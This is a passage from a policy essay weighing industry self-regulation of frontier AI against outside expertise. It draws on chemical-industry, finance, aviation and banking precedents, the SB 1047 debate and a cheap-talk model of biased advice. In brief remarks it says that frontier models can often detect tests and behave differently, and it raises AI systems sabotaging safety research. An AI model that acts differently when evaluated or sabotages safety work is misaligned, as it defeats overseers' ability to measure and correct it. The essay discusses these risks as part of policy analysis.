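King and Lenox say the evidence that members improved more slowly is weak. In the first test, the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The firmer finding is that Responsible Care did not make members improve faster than other companies. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in these years, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that the programme had not caused.

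They suggest that membership hid careless companies by making them look like careful ones. They also contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who often manage to police themselves. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch, but a polluting chemical company suffers mainly when the public notices, so its trade association can protect it by improving the industry's image without reducing the pollution.

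Self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by what King and Lenox call "informed outsiders", and Responsible Care later moved in that direction. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. King and Lenox had never run a chemical plant, but they had public data on every large one. A federal report credited them with a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

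The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023. It resembles the early Responsible Care more than INPO, because it has no legal powers, compulsory membership or government oversight, as an essay in Lawfare observes. When it began, Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) noted that it lacked concrete targets. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organization that tests AI systems, told Marketplace that relying on AI developers to understand the harms of their own models was like "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change".

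Anyone who wanted to repeat King and Lenox's study with AI companies would have little data to use. No law requires developers to publish comparable yearly figures on the harm their models do, and the quarterly risk summaries that California receives are confidential. Without such figures, outsiders may be unable to tell a developer that follows the Forum's advice carefully from one that ignores it.

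### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

People who live with a technology's effects can notice mistakes that experts miss, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers in Brian Wynne's study did after Chernobyl. In June 1986 the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, and its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. They based this forecast on studies of clay soils, which trap radioactive caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. But the farmers' hills have acid, peaty soil, and the caesium kept returning to the grass. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

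The farmers could have improved the scientists' experiments, even though they could not have corrected the chemistry. To test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, the scientists fenced sheep into small plots. Farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but the farmers needed that grass to feed their animals later in the year.

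AIDS activists in the United States had more success. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how they taught themselves virology and statistics until leading researchers took them seriously. They also knew what drug trials were like for patients. In an early trial of the drug AZT, some participants had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting a placebo, and some shared the real drug with others. Patients also took other medicines in secret, because they could have lost their place in the trial if they admitted it. Researchers who assumed that everyone followed the instructions were therefore mistaken about who had taken which drugs.

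Activists argued for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Some statisticians agreed, partly because doctors would learn more about ordinary patients from the results. By the early 1990s activists had seats on the committees that planned federally funded AIDS trials.

The activists could be wrong too. Many had wanted regulators to approve drugs that improved blood counts, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In 1993 a large European trial found that starting AZT early improved the counts but brought no lasting benefit, and some activists became more cautious. They knew from direct experience what was wrong with the trials, but they still needed a careful trial to find out whether the drug worked.

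Many people already have direct experience of AI, but its effects can be hard to recognize. A farmer knew which sheep he could not sell, whereas someone who is turned down for a job interview may never learn that software rejected her, so she can't report it.

Being right was also not enough to make experts listen. Researchers could not run AIDS trials without patients, which gave the activists bargaining power that the farmers lacked. Hollywood screenwriters had similar power in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the studios' use of AI. Patients whose hospital adopts an AI system and workers without a union usually lack that power.

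### A century of self-regulation in finance

A self-regulatory organization is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. In 2026, people most often proposed the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, as the model for AI. Supporters of this model included the US Treasury secretary and the head of Google DeepMind (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

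FINRA has the penalties that Responsible Care lacked. It can inspect, fine and expel brokers, and most brokers cannot stay in business without belonging to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA, reviews its rules and can overrule it.

Congress originally intended the SEC to be less involved. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the arrangement to a 1934 law that left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to change the exchanges' rules and enforce the law directly.

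Oversight still had gaps after that. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the difference between buying and selling prices wide. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police those dealers. As with Responsible Care, outsiders found the problem using public data.

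A more recent example is FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted". Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has a reason to find fault, but it based its list on public records of complaints and regulatory action, which others can check.

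Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, concludes from the history of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that self-regulatory organizations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He also worries about rules that would lock in the advantages of a few leading companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins argues in *Fear Itself* (2026) that AI companies are using alarm about their own technology to seek more freedom to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to take part in the decisions.

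The main argument for a private body is speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* (2026) points out that AI changes faster than federal agencies normally write rules. A private body could update its tests more often. But a private body that can put a company out of business needs public supervision, which takes time. The Cato Institute cites a federal appeals court that thought FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body with the power to block a model's release would face the same objection, and without that power it would have little more force than Responsible Care did in its early years.

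The agency in charge also must understand the industry well enough to notice when the private body is too lenient. The SEC has supervised stock markets since 1934 and knows the usual kinds of fraud. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argues that the knowledge gap between companies and regulators is wider in AI than in finance and will probably grow, because many of AI's risks are still unknown.

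Penalties are also harder to use in an industry with so few companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so if it expels one, customers will easily find another broker. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their fees would pay for the body that judged them. Expelling one could remove a model that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day, so the threat would be credible only if those customers could switch to another model quickly.

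## Where advice from outside experts goes wrong

Outsiders found the faults in Responsible Care and the Nasdaq market because they had good public data on chemical emissions and share prices. Outside experts on AI usually have less information, and some of their advice has been poor. The shortfall premise is the claim that nobody outside the developers could reach judgements as good as theirs. Bad advice supports that premise only if the experts would still have made the mistake with better access or after asking the right engineer a few questions.

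### Studies of outdated models

Officials who want to know what AI can do often turn to academic research. But researchers may take a year to publish a test, while developers release new models every few weeks or months. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. Where they could, they compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks.

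The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and larger model from the same company. The gap between the tested models and the best grew by about four points a year. Readers would struggle to notice it because fewer than one in five papers gave the date of the test, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

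Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical case. A medical team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no web search, tools or step-by-step reasoning. The abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper reports this as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and regulators start to cite it. Small handicaps like these can compound. If nine independent handicaps each left a model with 90% of its ability, the model would show only 39% of what it could do (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

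The true lag may be much smaller than the headline figure. In the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for many of the others. They also did not repeat any test on a newer model, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change.

The lag makes AI look weaker than it is, which would tend to make officials do too little. Outside forecasters also underestimated AI. Much of the problem could be fixed if researchers stated which model they tested, when and with what settings, and if their funders paid for access to current models. Neither step would help with models that never leave the company.

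### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear material

People with little experience of a technology tend to reason from one they know better. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (August 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. They pointed out that industry and government had made aircraft and drugs remarkably safe through deliberate effort, and cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let a company regulate itself.

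Two weeks later Anthropic (2024) used the same industry to argue for patience. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, the company wrote that prescriptive rules often work in "mature industries such as aerospace or automobiles", and that they might make sense for AI in as little as two or three years. The two sides disagreed about how mature AI safety was, and the history of aviation can't settle that question.

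Developers still borrow such comparisons. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens today's AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear material.

| Comparison | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A bad design can kill people who had no way to judge it, so independent experts should test it before anyone sells it. | Engineers understand why an aircraft flies. An approved design also stays much the same for years, while a model can gain new abilities when a customer connects it to new tools. |
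| Drugs | Careful trials can show whether a product is safe even if nobody fully understands how it works. | A drug has the same effect whether or not someone is testing it, but frontier models can often detect a test and behave differently. |
| Nuclear material | A few organizations control the scarce inputs, and one failure could harm people in many countries. | A thief can copy a model's weights any number of times, and the same model that helps an attacker also helps millions of ordinary users. |

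Each comparison is useful for one or two features, but it misleads when someone uses it to import a whole system of regulation. Amodei writes that a typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. An AI model delayed that long would be obsolete by the time it was released.

### Thresholds that count only training

A law has to define which models it covers, and legislators usually pick something that officials can count. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26. The main advantage of this measure is that a company can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test.

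The amount of training was once a fairly good guide to what a model could do. Developers have since learned to get more out of a finished model by using more computing power each time someone uses it, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning or to produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away but might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. The second model would fall below both thresholds, and neither rule counts the computation it uses after training.

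A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one, or by adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. That measure was about to become less reliable, because computation at the time of use was becoming important. OpenAI had good reason to know this, since it had been secretly developing o1, the reasoning model it released in September. But its letter of 21 August opposing the bill did not mention the change (OpenAI, 2024).

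But insiders have not found a better starting point. In a July letter to the chair of a committee considering the bill, Anthropic (2024) kept the same threshold and asked only that an agency be able to raise it. Amodei's 2026 proposal also relies on a computing threshold. Ansari thinks such thresholds are useful for a first screening but inadequate on their own.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses training computation as an example of a measure that can go wrong, and recommends making any legal threshold easy to change. SB 1047 partly met that standard. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's computation threshold, but the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not have lowered that figure. Officials would have needed a new law to cover a dangerous model that cost less to train.

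### Measures that nobody inside can carry out

Some outside proposals sound reasonable but are hard to follow in practice. Under an earlier draft of SB 1047, developers would have had to describe their safety tests before training began, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Anthropic objected that training can last several months, so staff could not specify every test in advance. The company also noted that one could read the draft as forbidding outsiders to test a model until someone had tested it, which would create a catch-22.

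Legislators could fix such problems once they heard about them. The final bill did not restrict using a model for "reasonable evaluation", and it let developers record test results "as and when reasonably possible".

The US government had less time for consultation in June 2026. Unlike a seller of uranium, who knows the buyer, Anthropic could obey the order to cut off foreign nationals only by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

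An insider's complaint that a rule is unworkable may also be wrong. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents was too short and would cause distraction, and asked for 15 days. California later chose 15 days and New York chose 72 hours, so legislators will be able to see whether the shorter deadline causes the distraction Anthropic predicted.

Developers have trouble writing workable rules even for themselves. Anthropic's leaders spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. In Anthropic's 2026 essay, Amodei adds that when requirements are a fixed list, trivial items can easily take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such problems are much easier to fix in a company's own policy than in a law.

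### How much more productive insiders are

A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, guesses that employees of a careful AI company are probably 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from that company's own models. Employees know which safety techniques the company already uses and have seen unpublished results. They also have more computing power, better models and permission to put a technique into practice.

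The range is too wide to support a firm conclusion. If the true figure is 3, a few dozen outside researchers could match a small safety team, but if it is 100, almost anyone who wants to make that company's models safer should apply for a job there. The estimate also applies only to a company that already wants to be careful. For other companies and other kinds of work, the post lists several tasks that suit outsiders better.

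- Testing for dangerous abilities and demonstrating them. People may suspect a company of hiding a bad result to avoid regulation, or of exaggerating one to create excitement.
- Public criticism. Employees could lose their jobs or shares, and many have signed confidentiality agreements.
- Checking companies' claims on behalf of a government, which requires people with no stake in any of them.
- Research that every company can use. Work done inside one company tends to stay there.

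Outsiders can also contribute conceptual work that current AI systems do little to speed up, since employees' access to better models gives them less of an advantage on such work. They can repeat a company's safety research in case an employee or an AI system sabotaged the original.

Most of the insiders' advantages in this estimate come from access, which companies can give outsiders without hiring them. *Let's have more partial insiders*, a reply on the same forum, argues that the link between working for a developer and seeing its best models "isn't a fact of nature". Specific people chose it and could change it, although that would complicate security. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders currently lack access than that they could never catch up.

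### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

Two general arguments suggest that some bad advice is unavoidable. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge a society depends on "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". Each person has a small part of it, often about one place or one moment. Hayek thought a central planner would therefore always be missing something important, while prices let people respond to what others know without anyone collecting it all.

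Dickinson (2026), a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators lack the knowledge to write ideal laws on AI. For self-driving cars, they would need to know how well the sensors work, which engineers could tell them. They would also need to know how people in each town treat traffic rules, what the local roads and weather are like, and how much safety each person would trade for convenience. Nobody can gather all of that, partly because people do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson would leave most problems with AI to general laws on fraud and injury, which courts can adapt case by case.

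The argument is much stronger for some rules than for others. Knowledge about how AI affects hospitals is scattered among thousands of nurses and patients, but a few specialist teams can find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Market prices also reflect little of the danger to strangers. Suing a company after a catastrophe would be a poor substitute for prevention, since the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

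Hayek's argument also counts against developers who plan for society. Dickinson applies it to any central decision maker, "however expert". In Anthropic's 2026 essay, Amodei mentions Hayek's point as a problem for regulators, but he also recommends wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and changes to drug approval. To predict whether a tax incentive would save jobs, he would need to know how employers across the country would respond. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but that doesn't show what a furniture maker would do with a tax credit. Amodei accepts that governments have economic data that his company lacks.

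### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described another problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

SB 1047 was a clear case of acting early. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's subject as harms from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Nobody could say exactly which tests such models would need. But if legislators waited until someone could, businesses might already rely on the models, and a developer might have published the weights of one, which could not then be recalled by law.

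Developers face the same dilemma. A company that offers a chatbot to schools knows more than anyone about the model, but it does not know how five years of use will affect children's writing. If the effect is bad, teachers may have planned their courses around the product by the time it shows. Releasing a product early is therefore as much of a gamble as regulating it early, so the dilemma does not justify letting developers decide alone. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse, which applies to product launches as much as to laws.

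### What SB 1047 required

The hardest test of outside advice on AI so far is SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have placed duties on developers of models above its thresholds.

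- Before training, protect the model from theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that described their tests and safeguards.
- Before releasing the model, or using it internally for more than training and evaluation, assess whether it could cause a critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could do neither.
- Every year from 2026, hire an independent auditor and publish the report with sensitive parts removed.
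- Report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, within 72 hours according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

The bill also protected whistleblowers and let the attorney general sue. Its limits on internal use went further than the reporting duties in the later California and New York laws.

Outside scientists disagreed about the bill. Bengio and colleagues called it the "bare minimum" and noted that it did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. They predicted that rejecting it would look like an even clearer mistake within a year, as more capable systems arrived. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, and Bengio (2024) replied to her in *Fortune* that it was a "light touch and measured first step".

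Insiders disagreed as well. OpenAI opposed the bill because it wanted federal rules, and warned that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the company's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

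In July Anthropic refused to support the bill, partly because state agencies "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models" and could be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It wanted the state to let companies write their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a disaster. After legislators adopted many of its amendments and dropped a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, Anthropic wrote in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

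Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He then enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

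### Who was right about the timing

In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see serious risks coming, but not what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law, he argues, might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic preferred transparency, so that legislators could learn from what developers disclosed and write precise rules later. He now thinks the risks have clearly arrived, and he wants binding rules. He worries that policymakers' first steps are "at least a year out of step" with AI.

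There is a good case that the insiders were right to wait. Reasoning models weakened the bill's main threshold within weeks, and even Anthropic was still finding faults in its own safety policy. Anthropic also forecast the timing well. In August 2024 it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and thought prescriptive rules might be appropriate in two or three. It announced Mythos Preview less than 20 months later, and Amodei called for binding rules just under two years after the forecast. Anthropic had warned that burdensome or illogical rules could turn people against AI safety laws in general, and a bad first law might have made a better one harder to pass in 2026.

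The text of SB 1047 supports the case for the outsiders. Amodei's proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. In 2024, SB 1047 named cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with serious crimes by AI systems acting with little human oversight. It also told developers to consider whether a model could help create another dangerous model. So it was possible to describe the general risks in 2024, even if the right tests for them were unclear.

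SB 1047 also let developers largely decide what went into their safety protocols, so it was less rigid than the kind of law Amodei warns about. Auditors would have started work in 2026, the year Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and officials would have had some experience supervising frontier companies. Amodei's current proposal is stricter than the bill in one important way, because it would make outside testing a condition of release. He had asked the US Senate for something similar in July 2023, which makes it harder to argue that only transparency rules were possible a year later.

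The evidence supports the insiders on the July draft and, more narrowly, the outsiders on the final bill. Anthropic's engineers and lawyers found defects that the bill's supporters had missed, and legislators fixed many within weeks. The main question left was whether to accept an imperfect law before the danger was obvious. Bengio and his co-signers judged that at least as well as the companies did, without having seen o1 or any other secret model. They also seem to have accepted the objection to rigid rules, since *The Merits of SB 813*, by Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, praised a later California bill for its ability to "adapt and evolve over time".

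## What happens when the best-informed adviser has a stake

Anthropic found real defects in SB 1047, but it would also have had to pay to comply with the bill. Legislators face this problem in every industry, because the people who know most about a rule are often the people it would restrict. The candour premise holds that developers report what they know and act on it. How far a regulator can rely on that depends on how much the developer's interests differ from the public's. Economists have worked out this relationship exactly for a simple case.

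### How much a biased adviser can reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser knows a fact that a decision-maker does not, and sends her a message. Sending the message has no direct effect on the adviser's payoff, and she cannot check whether it is true, which is why game theorists call it cheap talk. She then makes a decision that affects them both.

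Suppose a regulator has to set a safety rule on a scale from 0, the strictest, to 1, the most permissive. The best rule for the public, θ, depends on how dangerous a model is. The developer knows θ, but the regulator considers every value on the scale equally likely. The developer wants a rule that is more permissive than θ by a fixed amount, b, and both sides know b. If the regulator chooses rule y, her loss is (y − θ)² and the developer's is (y − θ − b)², so each side's loss quadruples when the rule is twice as far from the one it wants.

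The regulator cannot get the right number just by asking. If b is 0.05 and she believed whatever she heard, the developer would say 0.45 when the truth was 0.40. She would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would start saying 0.50, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. Vaguer messages can still be credible, but at b = 0.05 the regulator can believe at most three different ones.

| Message | Where the best rule lies | Rule the regulator sets |
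|---|---|---|
| "Be strict" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Be moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Be permissive" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

She can believe these messages because the developer gains nothing by sending the wrong one. When the best rule is 0.133, the developer wants 0.183, which is halfway between the strict rule (0.067) and the moderate one (0.300), so it has no preference between them. The developer prefers the strict rule when the best rule is below 0.133 and the moderate one when it is above.

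Each range is 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one before. The regulator therefore learns more from a developer's warning that its model is very dangerous than from an assurance that the model is fairly safe.

A range of width w adds w³/12 to the regulator's expected loss, so with three messages she loses (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12, or 0.0159, which is a typical error of about 0.13. If she ignored the developer and set the rule at 0.5, she would lose 0.0833, a typical error of 0.29. She does best by letting the developer choose. It would always pick a rule 0.05 too permissive, so she would lose 0.05², or 0.0025.

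Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this result holds more widely. A decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed party, instead of asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest between them is small compared with her uncertainty. This is the best theoretical argument for letting developers set the rules, because it allows them to be biased if their bias is small compared with the regulator's uncertainty.

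The next table shows how the regulator's expected loss changes with the bias. For comparison, deciding with no information always costs 0.0833.

| Bias (b) | Believable messages | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with limited delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
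| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The regulator would do better to make an uninformed decision than to delegate fully to the developer if the developer's bias, b, exceeds about 0.29 (the point where b² = 1/12).

The best arrangement *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) finds for this model is limited delegation, in which the developer may choose any rule up to 1 − b but nothing more permissive. At a bias of 0.05 the limit hardly matters, but at 0.30 it keeps delegation worthwhile. A mediator who can only make recommendations helps much less. At a bias of 0.05, even the best mediator reduces the loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158.

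Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A developer that fears a veto will propose whatever is likely to get approval, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

The regulator might instead hire an auditor with no stake in the outcome, though whether the auditor has a stake depends partly on who picks and pays them. If she follows the auditor's estimate, her expected loss is the auditor's average squared error. Following the auditor is therefore better than delegating fully to the developer whenever that error is below b², the square of the developer's bias. If the bias is 0.05, the auditor would typically have to come within 0.05 of the right answer. If the bias is 0.20, an error of 0.19 would be good enough, and someone who knew far less than the developer might manage that. Whether outsiders can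 replace insiders thus depends on the size of the insiders' stake as well as on the outsiders' skill.

### Where the model is too simple

Real rules cover more than one issue. OpenAI and a regulator probably both want to protect model weights from theft, but they may disagree about who should pay when a model causes harm. The regulator could reasonably trust the company's advice on security and seek a second opinion on liability.

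The model also leaves out penalties. A real company that lies to a regulator risks fines and prosecution, and its executives will want the regulator to believe them next year. Both are reasons for it to be more candid than the model predicts. On the other hand, the model favors developers by assuming that they know the right answer. If they are unbiased about the facts but sometimes wrong, the regulator's average loss from delegating is b² plus the developers' average squared error.

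People also behave differently from the players in the model. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which advisers revealed more than the theory predicts. Listeners sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes dismissed useful ones.

The assumption that everyone knows b matters most. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that trying to meet it by making advisers declare their interests can backfire. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who were paid more when the volunteers guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the volunteers guessed high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The volunteers allowed for the bias, but not enough. A senator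 who knows that a witness works for Google may likewise discount the testimony too little.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Originally, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to it. Under a system the FAA created in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the manufacturer chose and managed them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing was responsible for 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX early in the project, and for 79 of 91 by November 2016.

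The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without pilot input and relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and that an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 less than five months later. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

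The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several things that Boeing did not tell the FAA.

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds.
- In 2016 an employee who was authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on. According to Business Jet Traveler, they included the danger that MCAS would activate repeatedly.
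- The same year, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and then asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change.

Boeing had a clear financial reason to keep quiet about a new system on the 737 MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, and drawing attention to the system made such a requirement more likely. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee found a "culture of concealment".

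But not everyone involved was hiding something. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA had the right information and wanted to use it, but their careers depended on the company they were checking. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered saw potential "undue pressure" on their work, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA also mishandled information it had. Its managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed. More candour from Boeing would have helped only if the FAA had been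 willing to act on it.

Delegation does not always fail. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and American passenger airlines went most of the decade before the Lion Air accident without a major crash. One change was that Boeing's stake, and so b in the model, grew. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus jet, which made delays and extra training much more expensive. At the same time, the FAA gave Boeing more of the work. Frontier developers are under similar pressure from competitors, so a regulator who trusted one of them when that pressure was low would have reason to check again before a major release.

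### Banks that measured their own risk

Investigators studied Boeing because its aircraft had crashed, so it is hard to infer from this case how often companies abuse this kind of trust. A change in banking rules gives broader evidence.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Under an international agreement from 1988, a loan to almost any company required capital equal to 8% of its value, however risky the company was. This rule rewarded banks for choosing riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. The Basel II agreement of 2004 let banks estimate each borrower's risk with their own models if a supervisor approved them. A loan of €1 million that needed €80,000 of capital under the old rule might need only €40,000 if the bank's model rated the borrower safe.

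This seemed sensible because banks know their borrowers better than any official does. But it also let a bank save money by reporting less risk.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) examines the results in Germany. Germany adopted the new rules in 2007, and banks that used their own models phased them in one group of loans at a time. So for a while, a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rule. Comparing the two kinds of loans within a bank separates the effect of the rule from differences between banks.

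The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank expected 10 of 1,000 borrowers to default, the true number would be 15 to 20. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans made under the standard rule, even though the models rated them as less risky and the banks held less capital against them.

Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known about the extra risk but left it out of the figures they used to calculate their capital. The higher rates are stronger evidence of a lack of candour than the prediction errors alone, since an honest bank could have misjudged its borrowers during the 2008 financial crisis.

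Large banks gained the most. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that could not use the new approach. Supervisors had inspected and approved the models in advance, and they had far more experience with banking than any government has with frontier AI.

In 2017 the international committee behind the rules agreed that a bank's models may no longer reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital, below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. This is close to the limited delegation that Goltsman and colleagues recommend, because banks can still use what they know within that limit.

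An AI developer faces a similar temptation if it measures how dangerous its own models are and a low score saves it from adding costly safeguards. Outsiders would find it harder to catch an understated score, because Behn, Haselmann and Vig could compare forecasts with thousands of actual defaults, whereas AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar comparison.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, through money, staff, information or a shared outlook. The economist George Stigler made the classic case in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry". A regulation that protects a few companies from competition may earn each of them millions but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby hard and the customers hardly notice.

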